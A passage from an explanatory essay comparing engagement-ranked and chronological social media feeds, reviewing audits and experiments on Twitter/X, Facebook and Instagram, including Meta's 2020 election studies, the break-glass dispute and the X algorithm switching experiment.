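| Like 1, reply 0.5, share 0.5 | 0.21, 0.17, 0.05, 0.01 | A, B, C, D |
| Newest first | None | D, C, A, B |

If a like counts as 1 and replies and shares each have weight w, the photo and the attack tie when 0.20 + 0.02w = 0.10 + 0.14w, or w ≈ 0.83. The attack therefore ranks first when all three actions count equally, which a designer might consider the natural default. To rank the photo first, the platform has to give replies and shares a weight below about 0.83.

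Chronological order puts the attack last only because it is the oldest post. If its author had posted it a minute ago, it would come first. Chronological order puts D, the post the user is least likely to react to, at the top, and D's author will probably post again in about an hour.

### What people click and what they want

A defender of engagement ranking could say that the user in this example evidently wants to see the partisan attack, or they wouldn't reply to it. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences". The alternative is to ask people what they prefer, which gives their "stated preferences".

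In a theoretical analysis from 2022, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan question whether engagement shows what people want. They use a distinction from psychology between fast, intuitive "System 1" thinking and slower, more reflective "System 2" thinking. People often do things on impulse that they wouldn't choose on reflection. For example, someone might open an app to see a friend's holiday photos, spend an hour reading an argument between strangers, and regret it, even though the visit would look very successful in the engagement data.

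Even a platform that cared only about its users' welfare could misread engagement. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, higher engagement sometimes means that people are getting more of what they value, and sometimes only that the posts are harder to stop reading. In the 2023 preprint of *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues note that this analysis also suggests how platforms might find out whether they are serving System 1, the impulsive side of their users, too much. Measuring retention helps, since people who regret their visits may stop making them, but it doesn't help much when people return out of habit.

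There is now some evidence of such a gap on X. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from the users' feeds, and calculated which values X's ranking made more prominent. They then compared rankings of the values using a correlation, where 1 would mean that two rankings were identical and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

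Posts from accounts that people followed correlated moderately with their own values, at 0.30 on average. But the values that the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own values, with −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason. The posts that users liked and reposted tended to match their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less closely, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, but the code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. By August 2026 the usual ratio was 10. If people reply to posts that offend them, and the system shows them more such posts as a result, the mismatch could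 grow.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The data on individual reactions come from just 961 events and 149 people, and the study was observational. People may also want to see some posts that don't match their values. For example, someone who cares a lot about kindness may want to read about cruelty so they can do something about it.

### Newest first

A chronological feed avoids this problem because it doesn't learn from reactions, but it isn't completely independent of engagement. Narayanan explains that people usually use the term for a feed that also includes posts the user's contacts have reposted, as Twitter's did before 2016. Neither Facebook nor Twitter had a repost button at first. Once a platform adds one, its users amplify the posts that provoke them into reposting, even though each feed is sorted only by time.

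Frequent posters fill more of a chronological feed, and a user who doesn't read the whole feed is also more likely to see them at all. Suppose the accounts a user follows produce 60 posts an hour, and the user opens the app once a day and reads the latest 30. Those posts cover the last half hour. An account that posts once a day at a random time has a 1 in 48 chance of being seen that day, while one that posts every half hour is seen every day. The first account can improve its chances by learning when the user opens the app, without making its posts any better.

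X's engineers evidently think that frequent posting can be a problem even in an engagement-ranked feed. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%. A chronological feed has no such discount. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and a redesigned feed that ranked the most prolific posters lower and also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. The redesigned feed cut exposure to toxic posts while maintaining people's enjoyment of the platform. But it changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the rule about prolific posters contributed.

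People try to game both kinds of feed, and there is plenty of evidence of this on engagement-ranked ones. Internal analyses at Facebook in 2019 found that troll farms were running many of its top pages, mostly by copying posts that had already attracted lots of reactions. Direct evidence of gaming in chronological feeds is harder to find, perhaps because most large platforms no longer use them by default. Given the incentives, people would probably post more often, delete and repost old posts, or schedule posts for busy hours. Users can at least unfollow an account that does this, and a spammer's posts reach only people who follow the spammer or someone who reposts them.

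Chronological order also gives unpopular posts a better chance of being seen. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that Twitter's ranking reduced the visibility of tweets with no likes by about 88%. Some of those tweets were presumably dull, but the figure doesn't show how many deserved a larger audience, because the researchers counted the likes weeks after publication and a tweet that hardly anyone sees is unlikely to get any.

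Users spend less time on chronological feeds. Cunningham summarises company experiments in which engagement-ranked feeds kept more people using the service, with 1% to 9% more daily users and at least 10% more time spent. In one such test at Facebook in 2018, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling. In Meta's three-month experiments during the 2020 US election, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

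Defenders of ranking treat these numbers as evidence that people dislike chronological feeds. They might be right, since many users must find it annoying to scroll past twenty posts from the same account to reach a photo of their niece. But if Kleinberg and colleagues are right about impulsive use, some of the lost time may be time people didn't want to spend. The experiments can't separate these explanations unless researchers also ask users what they think.

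What a chronological feed contains depends on whom people follow and what other rules the company applies. In the 2018 Facebook test, users saw less political content than with the normal feed, whereas in 2020 the political share rose by 15%. The tests differed in feed design as well as year. The 2018 feed wasn't purely chronological, since it kept rules that stopped similar posts from appearing together and others that lowered harmful ones. Arcamona and colleagues also mention research in which chronological feeds showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources, which chronological order alone can't prevent because it ignores quality.

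Chronological order clearly affects who gets attention, but the choices behind it are fewer and easier to describe. A platform might want users to control their feeds by choosing whom to follow, or want a rule that anyone can check. Those are values too, and a user who would rather have an app find the best posts may not share them. Step 2 therefore applies less strongly to chronological feeds than to engagement ranking, where companies have to keep deciding how much weight to give an angry reply.

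### An audit of Twitter's feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of the two rules with what users say they want in the final version of the Twitter audit, published in *PNAS Nexus*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The researchers collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order. For each tweet, they reported the emotions it expressed, the emotions they felt, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about both parties' supporters.

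Milli and colleagues report differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers usually vary. Tweets in the engagement-ranked feed were 0.24 higher than those in the chronological feed in both partisanship and hostility towards the reader's opponents or own side, and 0.47 higher in anger. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading the engagement-ranked tweets (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). These effects are small to moderate, apart from the ones for anger.

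Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety from the engagement-ranked feed, but also more happiness. They wanted to see its tweets slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18. This is good evidence that Twitter's ranking rule was not giving people the politics they said they wanted, even though Twitter's own experiments showed that it kept them on the site for longer.

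All of these figures use the chronological feed as the baseline. Milli and colleagues say that engagement ranking "amplifies" hostile tweets, which is true relative to that baseline. With the engagement-ranked feed as the baseline, someone could use the same data to say that chronological order suppresses those tweets. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, but the second makes chronological order sound like the intervention.

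Milli and colleagues built a third feed, which ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want to. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the feed, with ties broken at random. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked one.

Ranking posts by what people say they want could reduce hostility, but it could also give people more of the views they already hold. Milli and colleagues found that a feed based on stated preferences was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly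 between the two feeds.

That also helps explain why, in Cunningham's account, platforms that asked users about sensitive posts were often disappointed to find that people felt fairly positive about the posts. People may dislike hostility in general and still enjoy it when it is aimed at their opponents.

The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the third feed, because it drew on only about twenty tweets per person, and engagement ranking had picked about half of those. A platform has far more posts to choose from, and users might well welcome polite ones from the other side if it could find them.

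The researchers then broke ties by favouring tweets without hostility towards the other side, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content compared with both of Twitter's feeds, without showing people more tweets from their own side. The tie-break is a modest civic objective of the kind that Phillips-Brown's account makes easiest to defend, because it only chooses between tweets that the main aim ranks equally. With just three possible scores for twenty tweets, there are many ties. A finer scale would produce fewer, and the civic objective would then have to override some preferences to have the same effect.

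The audit has other limits. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they read each tweet and answered questions about it, which is not how most people use a feed. The audit also did not track changes over time. People gradually follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and authors learn to write what it ranks highly, so engagement ranking had probably already changed what was in the chronological feed. If so, the audit may underestimate the long-run effect of engagement ranking. On the other hand, what people felt straight after reading a tweet may not last, and Meta's 2020 experiments found no significant effect on affective polarization.

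Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg tried to include this kind of feedback in a simulation, *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025). Language models with personas based on American survey data played the users of a very simple platform, where they could post, repost and follow each other. Partisan clusters formed, a few accounts got most of the attention, and more extreme voices gained an advantage, even though the platform had no elaborate engagement-ranking system. Larooij and Törnberg then tested six proposed remedies. One of them, a chronological feed, spread attention more evenly but increased the advantage of extreme content.

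The simulation shows that changing the order of posts might solve one problem and worsen another, and that some of the trouble may come from reposting and following, whatever the ranking rule. It is weak evidence about how real people would behave. A language model playing a partisan may act more like a stereotype than like a person, and it doesn't get bored, go to work or close the app. The results can't be used to estimate how large either effect of a chronological feed would be on a real platform.

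## The Meta experiments during the 2020 US election

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US presidential election and left others with the platforms' usual ranking.

The experiment was part of a joint project between Meta, which owns both platforms, and 17 outside academics. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. It could not censor findings, and the lead academics had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US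 Election Research Studies* (2023) quotes his view that the studies were rigorous and transparent, but that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

### Chronological order on Facebook and Instagram

The researchers recruited American adults through survey invitations at the top of their feeds. Participants agreed to share data on their platform activity, and the researchers invited them to complete five surveys and to let software track their internet use elsewhere. They could withdraw at any time. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. It covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

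Iyer reports that 193,880 Facebook users, 1.3% of those who saw the invitation, agreed to join the wider project. Those who joined were unusually heavy users. Even participants who kept the default feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American who used it at least once a month. The researchers therefore weighted their main survey results to make the samples resemble each platform's users.

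Participants with the chronological feed spent 37% more time on Facebook than the average user, while the default group spent 73% more. The chronological group therefore spent about 21% less time there than the default group (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79). On Instagram, time spent fell by 11%. Some of that time went to competitors. Iyer reports that the chronological group spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

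The feeds also contained different things. The Center for Social Media and Politics and Iyer give these figures, from which one can work out the chronological shares that they don't state directly:

| Type of content | Share of default feed | Share of chronological feed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, Facebook | 13.5% | 15.6% | +15.2% |
| Political, Instagram | 5.3% | 5.6% | +4.8% |
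| From untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | 4.4% | +68.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | 1.6% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil, Facebook | 3.2% | 1.8% | −43% |
| Uncivil, Instagram | 1.6% | No decrease | – |
| From like-minded sources, Facebook | 53.7% | 48.1% | −10% |
| From sources on the other side, Facebook | 20.7% | 18.7% | −10% |

The content not covered by the last two rows came from moderate friends and sources with ideologically mixed audiences. The chronological feed increased this share from 25.6% to 33.2% on Facebook, and showed people less content from both their own side and the other side.

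These figures are all shares of the feed, and people with the chronological feed spent less time looking at it. If the number of posts they saw fell in proportion to time spent, they would have seen about 9% fewer political posts on Facebook in total, even though politics made up more of their feed. They would still have seen about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources.

Meta's ranking system moves sources that repeatedly share misinformation further down the feed, as Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* notes. Switching to a chronological feed removed that demotion, which explains the increase in untrustworthy content.

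The chronological feed was better than the default by some civic standards and worse by others. It cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half, so someone who mainly wants politeness would choose it there, while someone who mainly wants reliable information would choose the default. The right choice for a person worried about echo chambers is less clear. Solomon Messing, a former Facebook researcher, points out in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that the default feed had more like-minded content overall but less *political* content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed.

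Neither feed was neutral in what it showed people, and the differences probably mattered to the parties too. Another study from the project examined political news links that had been posted at least 100 times on Facebook. Of the links that Meta's fact-checkers rated false, 97% had more conservative than liberal viewers, though links rated false were a very small fraction of the total. A rule that ranks repeat sources of misinformation lower can apply the same standard to everyone and still reduce one side's audience more. Removing the rule would benefit that same side, so a platform can't avoid the asymmetry by returning to chronological order.

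### Almost no change in attitudes

Before seeing the data, the researchers predicted that the chronological feed would reduce affective polarization, polarization on issues, knowledge of the campaign and political participation. The results supported almost none of these predictions.

The table gives the weighted estimates in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A confidence interval is roughly the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

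| Outcome | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) | 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.02) |
| Issue polarization | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.04) | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.03) |
| News knowledge | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.03) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.06) |

Self-reported turnout did not differ significantly either, and the researchers estimated it about as precisely. The only clear drop in participation was in political engagement on the platforms, such as liking or sharing political posts, which fell by 0.21 standard deviations among Facebook participants (0.20 to 0.22) and by 0.13 among Instagram participants (0.12 to 0.14).

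These intervals are narrow. If the standard deviation of a thermometer score were 25 degrees, 0.03 standard deviations would be less than one degree. The experiment can't exclude a change that small, but it makes a large average change over this period very unlikely.

### Removing reshares and like-minded sources

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports a companion experiment in which a team with the same lead researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users. This experiment also lasted three months and covered about 23,000 people, including those who kept the normal feed.

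Without reshares, the share of political content fell by nearly 20%, and political news fell from 6.2% of the feed to 2.5%. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%. Time on Facebook dropped only about 5%, less than it did without ranking. But Platformer reports that people saw more uncivil content, and participants' knowledge of recent news fell by 0.07 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.10). Andrew Guess, the lead researcher, told Princeton SPIA that although reshares spread misinformation, more of them come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

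Affective polarization again barely moved. The weighted estimate was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.04.

The third experiment dealt directly with echo chambers. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) first measured how common they were. The median American Facebook user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from sources with the opposite leaning. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Explicitly political posts made up just 6.9% of what the median user saw.

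Nyhan and colleagues then moved all posts from like-minded sources, including holiday photos and other non-political content, lower in some people's feeds. They used the strongest downranking that would not leave some users with nearly empty feeds. The analysis covered 23,377 people, half of them randomly assigned to the new ranking. On a typical day, someone in the control group saw 143 posts from like-minded sources out of 267, and someone in the treatment group saw 92 out of 255.

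Most of the replacement posts came from politically mixed or moderate sources rather than from opponents:

| Source of content | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Uncivil content also fell, from 3.15% of what people saw to 2.81%. But participants still favored their own side. They became more likely to react to the like-minded posts that remained, and somewhat less likely to react to any given post from the other side.

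Nyhan and colleagues chose in advance eight attitudes to measure, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. None changed significantly, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The researchers also tested 272 effects within particular groups, such as very ideological people or those with low digital literacy. None was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

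Later papers from the project add to this pattern. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization or turnout. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that a cut of about 70% in people's exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation also had no measurable effects on attitudes.

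### Why a null result does not make a feed neutral

The experiment compared two feeds and had no group without a feed, so it couldn't measure how much either one affected people. Its results therefore don't show that ranking rules are politically harmless. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quoted Wagner's summary that the changes to people's feeds "did not reduce polarization or improve political knowledge". That is accurate, but it describes only the difference between the two feeds. If both feeds made people 0.2 standard deviations more hostile, the estimated difference would still be zero.

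Attitudes are also only one kind of effect. A news publisher that loses a tenth of its readers because of a new ranking rule is harmed even if the remaining readers vote as before. The chronological feed shifted attention between polite and rude posts and between reliable and unreliable sources, so its effect on exposure was not neutral.

The design also limits what the researchers could detect. They changed the feeds of individuals, while almost everyone those individuals knew kept the default. A participant with a chronological feed could still see a post that a friend had found through Meta's ranking and shared. People who write posts also had no reason to change what they wrote, since nearly all of their audience still saw a ranked feed. Milli and colleagues call such a change a "general equilibrium" effect and note that Guess and colleagues' experiment could not capture it. If ranking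 makes politics more hostile mainly because politicians and journalists learn which posts spread, participants with either type of feed would have seen the results.

To measure such effects, researchers would need to change the rule for whole networks or regions. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) calls for experiments "at a relevant scale" and models of how social media affects society. Such experiments would require much more cooperation from platforms.

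Three months may also have been too short, as Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, suggested. They added that the platforms had existed for many years and that people have other sources of information. Earlier ranking may have left effects that a new feed doesn't undo, which is relevant to the experiment by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), who turned X's algorithm on for some users and off for others. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because they considered it more ethical than increasing it. They warn that increasing it might worsen polarization more than reducing it helps.

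These explanations are reasonable, but the evidence they explain went against a popular theory. Before 2023, many people expected that removing Facebook's ranking would make its users noticeably less polarized. The experiment greatly changed the feeds of tens of thousands of people during a bitter election, but their polarization did not noticeably fall. If engagement ranking contributes substantially to partisan hostility, it probably does so slowly or through its effects on society as a whole, and researchers have yet to demonstrate those effects directly.

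The null results weaken one argument for civic objectives and one for chronological order. Supporters of either can no longer assume that a better selection of posts will soon produce better attitudes. Other changes to the ranking rules could still have an effect. Meta's experiments changed the order of posts, the presence of reshares and the politics of the source, but none was designed specifically to demote posts expressing hostility to the other party. Rules of that kind need their own experiments, though given the null results, supporters should expect modest effects until those experiments show otherwise.

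### The dispute over the default feed

Another complication in the comparison became widely known only after publication. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, known as "break-glass" measures, many of them meant to slow the spread of claims about voter fraud. The control group's feed therefore changed during the experiment.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised the problem in a letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Guess and colleagues had found that the default Facebook feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. This is the same gap as the 68.8% increase in the table above, measured against the chronological feed instead of the default. Guess and colleagues' abstract mentioned the increase without saying that the default feed was unusual at the time. Bagchi and colleagues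 suspected that a large part of the gap came from the emergency measures.

They tested this with a separate Meta dataset that recorded how often Facebook users viewed links to news. They classified outlets using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades the factual reliability of news sources. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was around 24% lower than in the rest of the year they studied. Ratings from another company, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

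If the measures cut the share of untrustworthy content in the default feed by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the default feed's share would have been roughly 3.4% without them, instead of 2.6%. The chronological feed's 4.4% would still have been higher, but by roughly 28% rather than 69%.

This correction is probably too large in one respect, because the measures came nearly six weeks into a 13-week experiment. But Bagchi and colleagues note that election misinformation may have surged at the same time, which would have hidden some of the measures' effect, so the correction may also be too small. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of Meta's changes from those of other events that winter. The letter is good evidence that the size of the gap depended on the period,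 but it doesn't show what the gap would have been in an ordinary month.

Guess and colleagues replied that their conclusions stood. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they explained that they had compared the chronological feed with whatever ranking Facebook was using during the study. They had also warned in their original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Meta told Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Wagner said that Facebook had announced them publicly, but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

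*Science* did not correct the paper. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Thorp thought readers should know about the concerns but might miss a letter below the article. So he and Valda Vinson wrote an accompanying editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), which called for more research and stressed that the subject is complicated.

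A harsher critique, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, states in its abstract that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the measures, and treats this as a failure of transparency. The criticism seems fair even if the project's conclusions hold, because a reader in 2023 could not have understood what "the algorithm" was without knowing that it included emergency rules.

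The letter concerns untrustworthy content, and its implications for the attitude results are less certain. If the measures also made the default feed less inflammatory, the two groups saw more similar posts than they would have in a normal year, and any difference in attitudes would be harder to detect. But cutting untrustworthy content by 70% had no measurable effect on attitudes in the 2026 paper, so a somewhat larger gap in that content alone would probably not have changed the result. That experiment also ran during the 2020 election, though, and may share some of the same problems.

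### A baseline that moves

Details of most of the 63 measures remain secret. Jackson (2024) describes twelve in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, using a leaked congressional memo that he helped to write. Facebook used "proportional demotion" for posts that might be hate speech or incitement to violence. If its software classified a post as breaking the rules with 60% confidence, Facebook cut the post's distribution by 60%. Other measures demoted posts containing phrases associated with voter fraud, or news from publishers with low quality scores.

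Meta used different combinations of these measures at different times. It dropped the voter-fraud rule on 30 November and reversed the hate-speech measures in early December, then brought both back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. A participant in the control group could therefore have had different default feeds in October, mid-November and mid-December, which the published averages combine.

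The measures also complicate the usual description of the status quo as having no civic aims. Several of them ranked posts lower to protect public order or election integrity, so they resemble civic objectives, except that Meta did not publish the rules. For part of the experiment, the control group's feed was therefore engagement ranking with civic corrections, and the results are not a test of chronological order against pure engagement ranking.

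The experiment is still useful because random assignment allows a fair comparison between the chronological feed and whatever Meta was showing everyone else. But it provides weaker support for a general claim about "Facebook's algorithm", since the rule changed while the name stayed the same. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger makes a broader version of this criticism. He admires the studies' craft but argues that they provide precise numbers about platforms that change too quickly for anyone to repeat the work.

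A changing default also complicates the common objection that civic objectives interfere with the feed people would otherwise have. In November 2020 that feed already included rules against election falsehoods. Meta's removal of those rules could be described as ending an intervention, because it restored the normal feed from September, or as making one, because it gave untrustworthy publishers a larger audience than they had in November. Bagchi and colleagues report that some Facebook employees said the company removed the safeguards because it wanted growth. If so, the later default reflected a choice between two aims, and that choice wasn't neutral just because it restored an earlier default.

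Chronological order is a steadier baseline for experiments because researchers can apply the same rule in another year without a company's secret list of exceptions. But the feed's contents still depend on whom people follow and what those accounts post, so a comparison with chronological order in 2020 may not hold in 2026. Being easy to specify also doesn't make it the feed people are entitled to. Someone who objects to civic ranking because it departs from chronological order still has to explain why that should be the standard.

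## The X experiment on turning the algorithm on and off

Meta's experiments tested what happens when people lose an algorithm they already use. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when people gain one. They ran their experiment on X in summer 2023, without the company's help.

### Two experiments in one

X let users choose between two tabs. The algorithmic "For you" tab reordered posts from the accounts a user followed and added posts from accounts they didn't. The "Following" tab was chronological. Both were open to everyone, so the researchers could pay people to stay on one of them. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed surveys before and after a period of about seven weeks. They earned $2.50 for keeping to their assigned feed and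 returning for the second survey.

Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, so some people kept their old feed and others had to switch.

The experiment measures the effect of turning the algorithm on by comparing people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed with people who stayed on the chronological feed. It measures the effect of turning the algorithm off by comparing people who switched in the other direction with people who stayed on the algorithmic feed. The two effects would be equal and opposite if a feed influenced people only while they were using it.

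### What the algorithm added and removed

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. A language model then labelled each post's political leaning and the type of account it came from.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Any political content | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
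| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The posts in the algorithmic feed were also far more popular, with an average of 13,212 likes each against 2,781.

The algorithm's largest effect was to cut posts from news outlets by more than half. Liberal outlets fell from 8.5% of the feed to 3.7%, and conservative ones from 3.2% to 1.3%. These cuts were almost equal in proportion, but liberal outlets started with a larger share, so they lost nearly five percentage points while conservative outlets lost only about two. Activists' share of the feed grew. Liberal activists gained slightly more in percentage points, while conservative activists gained more relative to their starting share.

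Gauthier and colleagues conclude that X's algorithm promoted conservative content, which is true relative to the chronological feed. But liberal posts were nearly twice as common as conservative ones even in the algorithmic feed, no doubt partly because 46% of the participants were Democrats and only 21% were Republicans.

### Attitudes changed in only one direction

The second survey asked participants which policy issues mattered most to them and how they viewed the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. The table shows some of the answers for all four groups.

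| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Turning the algorithm on moved people in a conservative direction on all three measures. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. That is a small change for one person, but it is substantial for seven weeks of using a different tab if it holds across millions of users.

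Turning the algorithm off changed the index by a statistically insignificant 0.02 standard deviations, if anything also in a conservative direction. The groups in this comparison were about three times as large, so a small sample can't explain the lack of a significant effect. If the researchers had ignored people's starting feeds and compared everyone on one feed with everyone on the other, they would have found an average difference of roughly 0.02 standard deviations and probably reported that X's algorithm had no effect on political attitudes.

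Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off changed affective polarization or which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may be easier to change than political identities, which might take much longer to shift. The finding matches the Meta result and gives a platform that wants less partisan animosity no reason to prefer either feed. However, researchers who reranked hostile posts on X did change affective polarization.

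The attitude changes seem to have come mostly from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

### Accounts that people kept following

Turning the algorithm on had an effect that turning it off didn't reverse, and Gauthier and colleagues think this is because of whom people follow. The algorithmic feed shows users posts from accounts they don't follow. Users follow some of these accounts, which then appear in the chronological feed too, so people continue to see them after turning the algorithm off.

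The researchers checked this using lists of the accounts that 2,387 consenting participants followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. The switchers also followed more political activists, and the entire increase came from conservative activists. Turning the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

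The browser extension gave a more direct test, because it recorded what each person's chronological feed would have contained even if they were using the algorithmic one. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's *chronological* feeds was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) among those who had switched to the algorithm than among those who had stayed on the chronological feed, an increase of 60%. The share from conservative activists was 6.1 points higher. The two groups' chronological feeds had shown no such difference before the experiment. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and most of them had not started on the chronological feed, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

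This gives experimental support to Lum and Lazovich's point that a list of followed accounts is not a neutral starting point. Two people with chronological feeds can see different political content because one of them spent a summer on the algorithmic feed. Abolishing the algorithm would not give users the feeds they would have had without it. To do that, the platform would have to delete follows that people chose for themselves, which would be much more intrusive than reordering posts.

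A defender of chronological order can accept all this and still argue that a chronological feed respects users' choices, however they came to make them. People's choices always have causes, including recommendations from friends, and nobody forced these users to press "follow". This is a reasonable argument for chronological order, but it doesn't show that the feed is free of the algorithm's influence.

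The follow lists may not fully explain the lasting change in attitudes. People who have come to distrust Ukraine's president may go on distrusting him without reminders from their feed. The experiment can't easily separate the two explanations, because the researchers did not turn the algorithm on for a random group and then off again. The people who lost the algorithm were already using it, for reasons and lengths of time that the researchers didn't control. Gauthier and colleagues point out that studies in which people left Facebook did find political effects, as one would expect if followed accounts matter. But people who leave Facebook also lose everything else on it, so those effects may have other causes.

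### How far the results reach

The people who were switched to the algorithmic feed had previously made an active choice to use the chronological one. Those who made that choice were slightly older than the other participants, more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for serious news. Reweighting the two groups to resemble each other made little difference to the results. Still, the groups may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much people wanted to control what they saw, and this could explain some of the asymmetry.

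The researchers mostly had to trust participants to stay on their assigned feeds. About 85% reported doing so always or most of the time, and the extension showed that 89% of those who installed it were on the right feed. Participants ignoring their assignment is less worrying than the question of who chose which feed, because it would normally make a real effect look smaller.

The results also come from one platform at one time. During the experiment, Elon Musk had owned X for less than a year and had not yet endorsed Trump. X has since changed its ranking code considerably.

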